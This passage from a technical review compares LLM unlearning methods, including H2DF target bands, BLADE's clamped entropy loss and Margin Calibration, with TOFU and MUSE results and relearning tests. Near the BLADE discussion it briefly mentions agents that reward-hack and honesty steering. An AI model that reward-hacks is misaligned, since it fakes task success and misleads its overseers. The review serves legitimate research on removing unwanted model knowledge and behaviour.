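In a test on Gemma-3-1B with three random seeds, removing the limit cut Clark's steering score from 21.4 to 5.2. The score rises when answers change in the intended direction and falls when they change in the wrong direction or when answers to unrelated questions change. A limit on the output can therefore make steering more effective as well as safer.

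The formal guarantees are weaker. If every token stays within its budget, the chance that a steered text differs from an unsteered one is at most the sum of the budgets. But the smallest budget is 0.095, so after eleven tokens the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. Clark also derives a bound on perplexity, but it doesn't hold. Lowering the probability of "Poetry" from 0.02 to zero moves only 0.02 of the probability, well within budget, yet it makes the word's NLL infinite.

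Applying this limit to the forget set would block the suppression. With a budget of 0.29, the probability of "Historical" can fall only from 0.70 to 0.41 before the penalty starts, and that of a memorized token at 0.99 can fall only to about 0.87. The limit makes more sense on prompts where behavior should stay the same.

The budget also doesn't depend on where the probability goes. Moving 0.29 from "Historical" to "Romance" uses as much of the budget as moving it to "Poetry", just as a bounded adapter allows any correction whose entries are small enough. The rest of the training has to determine the direction of the change. In Clark's method, the random seed determines whether a strength of 1 makes the model more or less honest, and Clark finds out which afterwards with a small validation set.

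A shift small enough to stay within the budget can also reverse the answer to a yes-or-no question, if the unsteered model gives that answer a probability below about 0.74. Clark tested Gemma-3-1B on 1,360 moral dilemmas and on 40 control questions that honesty steering shouldn't affect, about arithmetic and matters such as a favorite color. Steering changed 30% of the answers on the honesty dilemmas and 47% on the control questions. Telling the model to be honest or dishonest instead changed 10% and 13%.

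## Target bands taken from text the model never saw

A developer can measure the probability the model assigns to similar text it never trained on, and lower the probability of the unwanted text to the same level. A limit on the adapter or on the output probabilities doesn't set this target, and Meek and colleagues picked their target loss by hand.

In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) used unseen text to decide when to stop gradient ascent. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model recalled it no better than the average unseen passage, and Cha and colleagues later used a similar stopping rule. This rule sets a minimum for forgetting but no maximum, so a model that has collapsed into gibberish also passes. Yao's proposed method, H2DF, builds the comparison into the loss, gives each example its own target and adds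 an upper limit.

### How the loss pushes toward the band

Before training, Yao computes the original model's NLL, averaged per token, on a calibration set, meaning text that resembles the forget set but lies outside the training data. For each unwanted example, the method selects calibration texts that match it in features such as length and subject, and takes two quantiles of their NLLs as a lower target $a$ and an upper target $b$. If $s$ is the current average NLL of the unwanted example, the loss is

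$$\mathcal{L} = h_\tau(a - s) + \gamma\, h_\tau(s - b), \qquad h_\tau(u) = \tau \ln\left(1 + e^{u/\tau}\right)$$

The function $h_\tau$ is a smooth hinge. It is close to zero when $u$ is well below zero and close to $u$ when $u$ is well above it, and $\tau$ sets how gradually it bends in between. The first term therefore penalizes too little suppression, and the second, with weight $\gamma$, penalizes too much. (Yao also adds a small penalty on the size of the LoRA weights.) The slope of the loss is

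$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s} = -\sigma\left(\frac{a-s}{\tau}\right) + \gamma\,\sigma\left(\frac{s-b}{\tau}\right)$$

For gradient ascent the slope is −1 at every NLL. Yao illustrates H2DF with a band from 1.4 to 2.2, which for a single token means a probability between about 0.25 and 0.11. With $\tau = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the slopes for "Historical" in the sentence about Carmen Montenegro's genre are:

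| Probability of "Historical" | NLL | Slope | Direction of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | −0.98 | down |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | −0.48 | down |
| 0.15 | 1.9 | 0.00 | none |
| 0.11 | 2.2 | +0.21 | up |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | +0.50 | up |

When the word's probability is 0.70, H2DF pushes it down almost as hard as gradient ascent does. At 0.01, gradient ascent still pushes it down, but H2DF pushes it back up at half strength.

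The push stops inside the band only where the two terms cancel, at a probability of about 0.15. At the lower edge it still has half its strength. The band in this example is only about three times as wide as $\tau$, so both hinges are still curved inside it. Without the upper term, the push fades quickly above the lower target but never reaches zero.

At a single position, H2DF moves the logits along the same path as gradient ascent but not as far, so the same words gain probability. When "Historical" settles at a probability of 0.15, "Romance" is at about 0.70 and "Fantasy" at 0.13. Ideal suppression to the same level would leave them at 0.57 and 0.23.

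The target also applies to the average over an answer, so one extremely unlikely token can still meet it for the whole answer.

### Choosing the comparable text

The accuracy of the targets depends on the calibration set. Yao bounds the sampling error with a standard inequality. With $n$ calibration texts, the estimated share of texts below any given NLL is within $\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$ of the true share, with 95% confidence. For all 1,521 calibration texts in the news experiments, that is 3.5 percentage points. For a group of 100 matched texts it is 14 points, so a target meant to be the median could lie anywhere from the 36th to the 64th percentile. The bound doesn't account for systematic differences between the calibration texts and the unwanted ones.

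Yao also matches on the original model's NLL, which is low for memorized text. This could defeat the purpose, because unseen texts with an equally low NLL would give a target close to the memorized text's current NLL. Coarse groups reduce this problem.

On TOFU, Yao takes the calibration questions from the remaining authors. If the model was trained on all 200 authors, as TOFU's design intends, it had already seen these questions. As a safeguard, Yao also sets each target at least 0.5 above the example's original NLL. The forget set's average NLL was 1.004 before unlearning, so the average target was at least 1.504. H2DF ended at 1.528, so the hand-picked 0.5 may have determined the result more than the calibration did.

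Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*, also set a target for each example. They argue that a fixed threshold is unreliable because the right stopping point depends on the model, the data and the individual example. In their runs, GradDiff pushed the loss on the forget set above that of a model retrained without that data. They show another language model a few of the retrained model's answers, have it predict the rest, and penalize the unlearned model for deviating from those predictions. Adding this penalty and two ways of reweighting the examples to NPO with a retain loss raised forget quality from 0.09 to 0.79 on the 10-author TOFU task. But the method needs sample answers from a retrained model, which most developers don't have.

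### Three seeds on TOFU

Yao tested H2DF on the 10-author task with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, and a rank-8 LoRA adapter. Each run took 500 steps with four questions per step, which amounts to ten passes through the forget set. TOFU runs used only the lower target. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three random seeds. Token F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

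| Method | Forget NLL | Retain NLL | Forget F1 | Retain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.595 ± 0.196 | 1.300 ± 0.190 | 0.310 ± 0.042 | 0.341 ± 0.054 |
| GradDiff | 1.499 ± 0.043 | 1.162 ± 0.051 | 0.348 ± 0.026 | 0.389 ± 0.032 |
| H2DF | 1.528 ± 0.049 | 1.165 ± 0.047 | 0.353 ± 0.022 | 0.394 ± 0.029 |

H2DF and GradDiff are indistinguishable here, and gradient ascent varies about four times as much in NLL as either. In one of its three runs, the NLL of both sets rose well above that in the other two. H2DF also trained on retained questions at every tenth step, which gradient ascent never did. Those questions may explain part of H2DF's steadiness, but Yao reports no TOFU run of H2DF without them to test this.

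Gradient ascent probably varies even more than this table suggests, because the three runs appear to start from the same fine-tuned model. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, separate the randomness of the original training from that of the unlearning run. If a researcher trains $I$ models and unlearns each one $J$ times, the variance of the average score is

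$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{1}{J}\,\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}\right)$$

Repeating unlearning on the same model shrinks only the second term. On the 2-author task, Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with five seeds and unlearned each model once. Gradient ascent's scores for utility and forget quality covered nearly the whole possible range. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports gradient ascent runs with five seeds on the same task and base model, apparently from a single fine-tuned model, with a utility of 0.596 and a standard deviation below 0.01. The starting model seems to matter far more than the randomness of the unlearning run.

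Even the order in which a model learned its earlier training data affects how fast unlearning works. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then unlearned the dataset that had taught them to refuse unsafe requests. On Llama with 8 billion weights, one epoch of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of refusals by 14.9 in one order and by 2.9 in another. Unlearning was slowest when the model had learned the refusal dataset last. Results also varied with the order for NPO and SimNPO.

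A number of steps that works on one model may therefore do too much or too little on another, which is a reason to put the target in the loss. For a linear regression trained in two stages, Yu and colleagues prove that gradient ascent makes the predictions of two such models diverge exponentially. After enough steps, at most one of them can match a model retrained without the forget set. A target would limit the divergence by stopping the ascent, but it wouldn't remove the differences between the models.

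### News articles

The MOX experiments used the news benchmark from *MUSE*, which Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built from BBC articles published after August 2023. They split the articles at random into forget, retain and holdout sets, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which predates the articles, on the first two. Besides the scores for reproducing articles and answering questions, they use a privacy score called PrivLeak.

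An outsider can often tell whether a model trained on a text, because the text's NLL is unusually low. Lee and colleagues point out that an unusually high NLL is also revealing, since ordinary unseen text doesn't have one. A patient whose record was removed from a medical model would not want anyone to detect that it was ever there. PrivLeak measures how well a test can separate forgotten articles from holdout articles using the unlearned model, compared with a retrained model. Zero is ideal, a large negative value means too little suppression, and a large positive value means too much. GradDiff scored 108, while gradient ascent with a KL penalty on the retain set scored −96. Plain gradient ascent scored a near-ideal 5 even though it had destroyed the model, so PrivLeak should be paired with a measure of the model's ability.

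Yao used both targets on these articles, setting the lower one at the median of the calibration NLLs and the upper one at the 90th percentile. Runs lasted up to 50 steps with batches of four. The next table shows results from one seed. Its "separated" column gives the chance that a test based on NLL picks out the forgotten article when given one forgotten and one unseen article. The ideal is 50%.

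| Method | Forget NLL | Retain NLL | Separated | Forget set inside the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.576 | 0.761 | 98.1% | 1.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.865 | 2.018 | 93.4% | 7.1% |
| NPO | 1.858 | 2.010 | 93.4% | 7.2% |
| GradDiff | 1.379 | 1.546 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| SimNPO | 1.513 | 1.597 | 95.5% | 14.4% |
| H2DF | 1.557 | 1.666 | 94.9% | 13.1% |

None of these methods suppressed the forget set selectively. H2DF raised the forget set's NLL by 0.98 and the retain set's by 0.91. It damaged the retain set less than gradient ascent did, but it also suppressed the forget set less.

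H2DF didn't beat SimNPO overall either. SimNPO had the lower retain NLL, more articles inside the band and slightly less verbatim reproduction (19.3 against 20.7), while H2DF scored slightly higher on questions about retained articles (38.7 against 38.3). Both scored more than 15 points below the original 54 on those questions.

PrivLeak was −96.5 for H2DF, compared with −99.8 before unlearning. Yao doesn't interpret the sign, but by Lee and colleagues' definition this is severe under-suppression. An outsider could still identify nearly all of the forgotten articles, although H2DF aims to give them the NLL of unseen text. A likely reason is that Yao computes the targets once, from the original model. If unlearning also makes unseen news articles less likely, the gap between them and the forgotten articles stays almost as wide.

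### Overshooting and undershooting the band

If the forgotten articles had the same NLLs as unseen ones, 50% would be below the median, 40% inside the band and 10% above it. Yao's checkpoint rule therefore chooses the saved model whose share of forgotten articles below the median is closest to 50%. The loss, however, pushes every article above the median. The table compares versions of H2DF on 200 validation examples.

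| Version | Step | Retain NLL | Below the band | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both targets | 40 | 1.598 | 57.5% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| Both targets | 50 | 1.852 | 28.0% | 16.0% | 56.0% |
| Lower target only | 40 | 1.790 | 43.5% | 9.5% | 47.0% |
| Lower target only | 50 | 2.171 | 12.5% | 8.0% | 79.5% |
| Both targets, with retained articles | 50 | 1.195 | 90.5% | 2.0% | 7.5% |

At step 40, the upper target reduced the share of articles above the band from 47% to 30% and lowered the retain NLL. At step 50, 56% were above the band despite the upper target. Occasional training on retained articles instead left 90.5% below the band.

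The targets were unlikely to control each article separately, because the upper target can bring an article's NLL back down only when that article is in the batch. Forty steps with batches of four cover at most 160 of the 888 articles in the forget set, so the NLL of most articles rose only because of updates on others. Liu and colleagues also saw the loss rise steadily on examples outside the current batch.

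The results also depended on the random seed. The checkpoint rule chose step 40 for one seed and step 50 for the other two. In one of the step-50 runs, 93% of the articles were still below the lower target at the final step, and the average NLL was 0.956, compared with about 1.53 for the other seeds. So even with calibrated targets, a developer has to track how many examples have reached the band and adjust the length of training.

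### Stopping when the model is uncertain

BLADE needs no unseen text. Its forgetting loss, clamped entropy, ignores how likely the unwanted token is and looks only at how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\; c \ln V - H(p_t)\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the forgotten text, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $\ln V$ is the highest possible value of the entropy $H$, reached when all tokens are equally likely. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues set the fraction $c$ to 0.7. Once the entropy at a position exceeds 70% of its maximum, the gradient there is zero. The loss therefore lies between 0 and $0.7\ln V$, which is about 7.3 for Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

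They also prove that the gradient for each token is at most $(2B + \ln V)\,G$, where $B$ limits the size of the logits and $G$ limits how fast the logits change with the weights. Gradient ascent's gradient is bounded too. Its gradient with respect to the logits never exceeds a length of $\sqrt{2}$, so under the same assumption its gradient with respect to the weights is at most $\sqrt{2}\,G$. The two methods differ in practice because clamped entropy stops pushing on the logits.

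Until entropy reaches the threshold, clamped entropy flattens the probabilities instead of shifting probability toward the runner-up. In the Montenegro sentence, it lowers the logit of "Historical" with a force of 0.35 and raises those of "Romance", "Fantasy" and "Poetry" with forces of 0.15, 0.13 and 0.06. With only four possible tokens, the threshold is 0.97, and a single step with a learning rate of 1 passes it while "Historical" still has a probability of 0.59. The ideal result, with "Historical" at 0.01 and the other words in their original proportions, has an entropy of 0.85, the same as the original model's, so reaching it would not lower the loss.

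With a real vocabulary, the threshold requires much more entropy. An entropy of 7.3 is equivalent to an even choice among about 1,400 tokens, far more than the number of sensible next words in almost any sentence. A distribution that meets the threshold could still give the unwanted token a probability of up to 0.36 if the remaining probability were spread evenly over the vocabulary.

### What BLADE's results owe to the loss

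To protect performance on the retain set, BLADE takes three ordinary training steps on retained text before every forgetting step. It also limits the retain loss, adding a penalty whose weight rises quickly when the loss exceeds the limit and falls slowly afterwards. BLADE updates only LoRA adapters.

The table shows results for forgetting 20 TOFU authors with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, averaged over five seeds. PDU is another method that also limits the retain loss but uses a different forgetting loss.

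| Method | Utility | Probability of forgotten answers | ROUGE-L on forgotten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the authors | 0.591 | 0.116 | 0.379 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| NPO | 0.393 | 0.213 | 0.210 |
| PDU | 0.592 | 0.004 | 0.065 |
| BLADE | 0.593 | 0.009 | 0.039 |

BLADE removed the answers almost completely and kept utility at the retrained model's level. PDU did about as well, and slightly better with a larger model. The news articles were harder for every method, probably because the forgotten and retained articles use nearly the same vocabulary. BLADE scored 49 on questions about the retained articles, compared with H2DF's 39, but it also scored higher on questions about the forgotten articles, with 55 to H2DF's 46. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues made the forget set four times as large, or applied four removal requests in a row, BLADE's combined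 score stayed between 0.52 and 0.55, while PDU's fell from 0.58 to almost zero.

They also replaced parts of BLADE in a test of removing the Harry Potter books from Llama-2-7B. The combined score averages forgetting and retained knowledge.

| Version | Combined score | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Full BLADE | 0.823 | 0.658 |
| Entropy loss with no stopping point | 0.780 | 0.604 |
| No limit on the retain loss | 0.233 | 0.092 |
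| Gradient ascent as the forgetting loss | 0.160 | 0.060 |
| NPO as the forgetting loss | 0.009 | 0.662 |

Gradient ascent ruined the model even with the retain set protected. NPO failed because it left the memorized passages almost untouched. The stopping point made a modest difference, and the limit on the retain loss made a large one. The threshold's exact level mattered little, as varying $c$ from 0.1 to 1 on the 2-author TOFU task changed the combined score by at most 0.045.

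### "Unseen" and "uncertain" as definitions of enough

A model that never saw a text can still predict some of its words. Asked about an unknown author, it would write a fluent but wrong answer and be nearly sure of the "is" in the middle. Clamped entropy makes the model uncertain about "is" as well. When asked the gender of a forgotten author, BLADE's model wrote word fragments. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues consider this an advantage because an obvious non-answer is less misleading than a plausible false one, and they suggest software could replace it with "I don't know".

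Their combined score for TOFU also favors this outcome. It rewards low probability and low overlap without limit, so a score above the retrained model's doesn't indicate a closer match to it. On the 20-author task, BLADE scores 0.803 and the retrained model scores 0.677.

The privacy results support the same conclusion. On TOFU, BLADE's PrivLeak was between 50 and 88, which Lee and colleagues would call over-suppression. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues interpret the positive values as clean forgetting because the model still performs well elsewhere. But anyone who sees a model write fragments about one author and normal sentences about all others can guess that someone had that author removed.

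High uncertainty doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. After one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set, BLADE's combined score dropped by 69% on average, and PDU's by 61%.

For deletion requests, the NLL of unseen text is the better target in principle, though H2DF does not yet reach it reliably. Neither target fits a habit such as reward hacking well. A developer wants the agent to hack less often than chance, and there may be no comparable unseen text to calibrate on. Making the agent's next token uncertain wherever it would have hacked could prevent the hack, but the agent would also stop reasoning coherently and fail to submit honest work.

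## Margin calibration and losses that stop too early

Developers use saturating losses and target bands to stop training before it damages the model. Yin and colleagues argue that on TOFU, nearly every method stops too early, leaving the forgotten answers easy to bring back with a little more training. Their method, Margin Calibration, keeps training against a token after it has become unlikely.

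### Relearning as a test of suppression

A model that stops giving an answer after unlearning may still hold the information in its weights. To check, researchers briefly fine-tune the model on a small part of the forget set and then ask about the rest. If it again gives answers that weren't in the new training data, the weights probably still held them.

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) used an early version of this test, which required that the new training data give no direct information about the test questions. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrains every model in the same way, with little compute, so that the result reflects how easily the text returns rather than how much effort went into retrieving it.

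The test also needs a control. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) used a Llama model with 1 billion weights that had not been trained on the TOFU authors to be forgotten. The paper measured extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete an answer from its first few words. Retraining on forget examples raised it from 0.064 to 0.081 in the control, and from 0.126 to 0.197 in a model that had unlearned the authors with NPO. Most of the rise after NPO therefore came from something that remained in the weights.

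Without a control, a rise in accuracy after retraining is weaker evidence that a model has recovered memories. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on held-out questions, which it could not have memorized. The benchmark has regularities that a model can learn from some questions and apply to others, so retraining can teach a model things that look like recovered memories.

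A low score is also ambiguous, because a model that can no longer write sentences won't recover much text either. Chen and colleagues write that "a utility-collapsed model is not meaningfully robust."

### The answer margin

Yin and colleagues explain relearning with a quantity they call the answer margin. For the correct token $y_t$ at position $t$ of a forgotten answer, it is the gap in log probability between that token and its strongest rival:

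$$m(t) = \ln p(y_t) - \ln \max_{v \neq y_t} p(v)$$

In the sentence about Carmen Montenegro's genre, "Historical" starts with probability 0.70 and "Romance" with 0.20, so the margin is 1.25. Ideal suppression lowers "Historical" to 0.01 and raises "Romance" to 0.66, which makes the margin −4.19. The margin is positive only if the correct token is the model's top choice.

The NLL doesn't determine the margin. If "Historical" has a probability of 0.01, its NLL is 4.6 regardless of the other words' probabilities. The margin is −4.6 if a single rival has a probability of 0.97, but it is above zero if thousands of words share the rest and none of them reaches 0.01.

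Most tokens in an answer are easy to predict even for a model that knows nothing about the author, so Yin and colleagues measure the margin only at the position in each answer where the model's prediction has the highest entropy. They average this margin over the forgotten questions and compare it with the same average for a reference model, which in this section means a model trained only on the retain set. If the unlearned model has the higher average, it still favors the forgotten answers more than a model that never saw them does.

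### The margin cliff

On the 20-author TOFU task, the reference model with 1 billion weights had an average margin of −4.01, which makes the strongest rival about 55 times as likely as the correct token. Yin and colleagues tested fourteen unlearning methods on the same model, and the margins ended between −2.33 and −0.14, so the strongest rival was at most about ten times as likely. The methods included GradDiff, RMU, NPO, SimNPO, UNDIAL and seven variants that try to harden NPO against relearning.

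Yin and colleagues repeated this with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion weights. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size, the margin stayed above the reference model's. The exception was GradDiff on the largest model, where training had ruined the model's general ability. They call this pattern the margin cliff, and say a method crosses the cliff when it brings the margin down to the reference model's level.

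The pattern didn't appear on the MUSE news articles. Eleven of thirteen methods ended within 1.1 of the reference model's margin there, and the other two, UNDIAL and PDU, ended well above it. So the margin cliff may have more to do with TOFU's short factual answers than with unlearning in general.

### Why training might settle above the reference model

The proposed explanation is that the margin stops falling when the saturating loss's fading push is matched by the opposing push from the retain loss. The retain loss pushes back because forgotten and retained answers share many word pairs, so suppressing a phrase in the forgotten answers also makes it less likely in the retained ones.

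Yin and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If the correct token has probability $p$, its strongest rival can have at most $1-p$, and therefore

$$m(t) \ge \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side is the token's log-odds. The theorem assumes that the retain loss keeps the average log-odds above some floor. If that floor is higher than the reference model's margin, the unlearned model's margin must also be higher than the reference model's.

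The inequality is always true, so the argument depends on the floor, which Yin and colleagues assume and don't derive. They measured the log-odds, which were already above the reference model's margin in 34 of the 42 combinations. This confirms that the models stopped too high, which the margins had shown directly, but it doesn't show that the retain loss kept them there.

Saturation can't be the whole reason either, because four of the fourteen methods (GradDiff, RMU, PDU and UNDIAL) don't saturate. Yin and colleagues assume the floor for these four. On the smallest model, two of them were at the ends of the band, GradDiff with the lowest margin of all fourteen and UNDIAL with the highest.

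Some of the runs may have been too weak. CRNPO, one of the hardened versions of NPO, still averaged 0.89 across four measures of how well the model knew the answers it was meant to forget, where 1 is perfect recall. In *Cascade* (2026), SimNPO lowered the probability of such answers only from 0.88 to 0.84 on the same task and model size. A push that fades at low probabilities can hardly have stopped training at a probability that high. Yin and colleagues argue that longer training would not help because the balance point stays where it is, but this applies only to runs that have reached that point.

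Other results suggest that a fading loss need not leave a model fragile. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) replaced AdamW, which adjusts each weight separately, with an optimizer that accounts for the structure of whole weight matrices. NPO then stayed close to a model trained only on the retain set throughout relearning, although the loss function was the same.

Chen and colleagues look at which weights unlearning changes. Training moves a weight only to the extent that the training text activates its input. If unlearning changes weights that mainly the forgotten text uses, later training on other text will mostly leave the change alone. They scored unlearned models on how concentrated the changes were in such weights. This score predicted the amount of recovered text much better (rank correlation −0.78) than the total distance the weights had moved (−0.36).

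### The Margin Calibration loss

Margin Calibration penalizes every token whose margin is above the reference model's margin $m_{\text{ref}}(t)$ for the same token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\left(1 + e^{\kappa\,(m(t) - m_{\text{ref}}(t))}\right)$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\kappa$, which Yin and colleagues set to 5, controls how sharply the penalty bends. The penalty is the smooth hinge from H2DF with $\tau = 0.2$, applied to margins, but it lacks H2DF's upper target, which counteracts excessive suppression.

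Softmax divides both probabilities in the margin by the same total, so the margin equals the difference between the two logits, $z_y - z_v$. Leaving out the factor $1/T$, the loss therefore pushes the correct token's logit down and the strongest rival's logit up with the same force,

$$s = \sigma\big(\kappa\,(m - m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

and leaves all other logits alone. The force depends on the distance to the reference model and not on the token's probability. Suppose the reference margin in the Montenegro sentence is −4.19. The force is almost exactly 1 when "Historical" is at 0.70, and still above 0.99 when the margin has fallen to −3. It is 0.5 at the reference margin and 0.007 one unit below it.

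Margin Calibration also lowers the remaining probabilities, because it pushes up the strongest rival. With small steps, "Romance" is at 0.96 and "Fantasy" at 0.02 by the time "Historical" reaches 0.01. This result is worse than with gradient ascent and slightly better than with inverted hinge loss. The reference margin can't prevent it, since many different distributions over the other words have a margin of −4.19.

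A second term, with a weight of 0.05, protects the model's general behavior. It penalizes the KL divergence from the reference model's predictions to those of the model in training, measured on Alpaca, a set of general instructions unrelated to the TOFU authors. Yin and colleagues chose unrelated instructions over the retain set because a margin penalty on the retain set would partly counteract the forgetting of names and words that both sets contain.

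The experiments start from a model already unlearned with another method, keep that method's loss, and add the two new terms during a short LoRA run. All the main results use the same settings.

### Less recovered text and lower utility

On the 20-author task with the smallest model, Yin and colleagues briefly retrained the model on some of the forget examples, then measured recovered text on the others as the ROUGE-L overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. The table shows seven of the fourteen methods, and its last column gives the margin after calibration minus the reference model's margin. JensUn trains the model toward a fixed target distribution that gives the unwanted token almost no probability.

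| Starting method | Recovered text before | Recovered text after | Utility before | Utility after | Margin relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.11 | −91 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.00 | −82 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 | −4.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.18 | −43 |
| CRNPO | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.04 | −0.9 |
| UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.21 | +1.8 |
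| JensUn | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.09 | −73 |
| Average of all fourteen | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.11 | −30.8 |

Recovered text fell for every method, from 0.41 to 0.18 on average. It also fell in all 97 comparisons across model sizes, forget-set sizes, random seeds, a second model family and the news articles. On the news articles, it could fall only slightly, since the average was already 0.05 before calibration.

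The size of the drop is harder to interpret than its direction. In the BLADE comparison, a model of this size that never saw the authors scores about 0.38. Unless Yin and colleagues compute the score very differently, the average of 0.41 is only slightly above what a model gets by writing fluent wrong answers, NPO's 0.35 is below it, and the calibrated models' 0.18 is far below it. *ReLearn* (2025) criticizes ROUGE-L for treating all tokens equally, so a model can lose points for getting either "The author's full name is" or the name itself wrong.

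In one example, calibration kept a fact hidden even after retraining, but the model's answer was gibberish until then. The question asked for the name of an author born in Taipei. The GradDiff model gave a wrong name and, after retraining, the right one, Hsiao Yun-Hwa. The calibrated model first wrote a string of question marks and apostrophes, and after retraining it wrote fluently that the name was not provided.

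Utility fell sharply. Yin and colleagues took the "before" scores from the standard TOFU evaluation software and the "after" scores from their own, which gives lower numbers. When both sets of scores come from their own software, average utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11, and 13 of the 14 methods lost some. The drop was nearly the same for the 3-billion-weight model, from an average of 0.25 to 0.10. RMU had one of the lowest amounts of recovered text, but its utility was zero.

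Yin and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to the benchmark, because MMLU scores held up better. Of the fourteen calibrated models with 3 or 8 billion weights, eleven stayed within 0.03 of their MMLU accuracy before calibration. But JensUn's accuracy on the largest model fell from 0.67 to 0.24, about the level of guessing, and three methods fell close to that level on the smallest model. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) also found that models with 1 billion weights often "over-forget", and attributes this partly to their weak performance before unlearning. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, so it doesn't test whether the calibrated models still write well.

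To separate the effects of the two terms, Yin and colleagues ran parts of the method on five of the starting models. The hinge alone gave a utility of 0.091 and recovered text of 0.157. Adding the penalty on unrelated instructions raised utility to 0.149 and recovered text to 0.184. That utility is still far below the 0.59 of a model trained without the forgotten authors. Gradient ascent, which had destroyed the model, left even less recovered text, 0.040, so it would have ranked first on the relearning test alone.

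### How far below the reference model the margins end

The margin averages −30.8 relative to the reference model, which never saw the text. The odds of the correct token against its strongest rival are therefore about 24 trillion times lower than in the reference model, so this isn't targeted suppression if the goal is to match that model's behavior.

The methods vary widely around the average. Five of them (GradDiff, RMU, PDU, SimNPO and JensUn) account for nearly all of the spread, and the other nine average about −5. The hinge can't directly cause the five methods' very low margins, because its push is almost gone one unit below the reference margin. The starting method's own loss is a more likely cause. When Yin and colleagues switched off GradDiff's forgetting loss during calibration, recovered text rose from 0.16 to 0.30. Much of GradDiff's protection therefore came from continued gradient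 ascent.

Overshooting shows up in the other tests as well. Only two calibrated models, CRNPO and a similar variant called RSNPO, passed the usual forget-quality threshold of 0.05. Their margins also ended closest below the reference model's, at −0.9 and −1.0. Their utility was 0.04 and 0.07, so even the models that resembled the reference model on the forgotten authors had lost most of their performance on the rest of TOFU.

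Privacy improved less than it appears from the raw scores. Calibration reduced how often a test based on NLL picked the forgotten text out of a pair from 85% to 17%, but an outsider who reverses the test's answers is right 83% of the time. Averaged over five such tests, the distance from chance barely changed, falling from 0.33 to 0.32.

The extra depth probably doesn't last either. Yin and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much a given amount of retraining can raise the margin. On a sample of forty answers, retraining raised the calibrated GradDiff model's margin by 102 and the calibrated NPO model's by 7.2. The proven limits were 12,641 and 335, too loose to guarantee that either model stays below the reference margin. The measured increases are larger than the distances in the table, 91 and 4.0, so retraining probably brought both models back above the reference margin. The models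 still recovered less text than before calibration, so the margin at one position doesn't fully explain how much text retraining recovers.

Yin and colleagues also report rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.91 between margin and recovered text, depending on model size. But they pooled models from before and after calibration. Calibration lowers both margin and recovered text, so some of the correlation would appear even if the margin itself had no effect on recovery.

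Yin and colleagues tried stopping calibration early, when the margin was still 2, 5 or 10 below the reference model's, but GradDiff's utility was zero each time, lower than with the full run. They conclude that the damage comes from training against the wrong tokens, such as ordinary words that also appear in retained answers. Raising the weight of the penalty on unrelated instructions from 0.05 to 0.2 worked better for GradDiff, increasing utility from 0.11 to 0.22 and reducing recovered text from 0.16 to 0.05. For SimNPO, however, the same change increased recovered text from 0.03 to 0.19.

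They also tried multiplying each token's hinge by $1 - p_{\text{ref}}$, where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the reference model gives that token. This nearly switches off the push on words like "is", which any fluent model would predict, and keeps it on the author's name or genre. Of their experiments, this is the closest to targeted suppression. Utility rose from 0.21 to 0.29 for NPO and from 0.04 to 0.11 for CRNPO, with slightly more recovered text. Utility fell for GradDiff and SimNPO, whose own losses were still pushing hard.

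### Calibrating without a retrained model

Developers seldom have a model trained only on the retain set, so Yin and colleagues also tested a version that uses the model from before unlearning instead. The hinge on forgotten answers then has almost no effect, because the starting method has already pushed the margins below that model's. A second hinge replaces the penalty on unrelated instructions and keeps the margins on retained text at their level before unlearning.

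On the same task, recovered text averaged 0.20, compared with 0.18 for the original version and 0.41 without calibration. Average utility fell further, from 0.11 to 0.07, although five of the fourteen models regained some utility.

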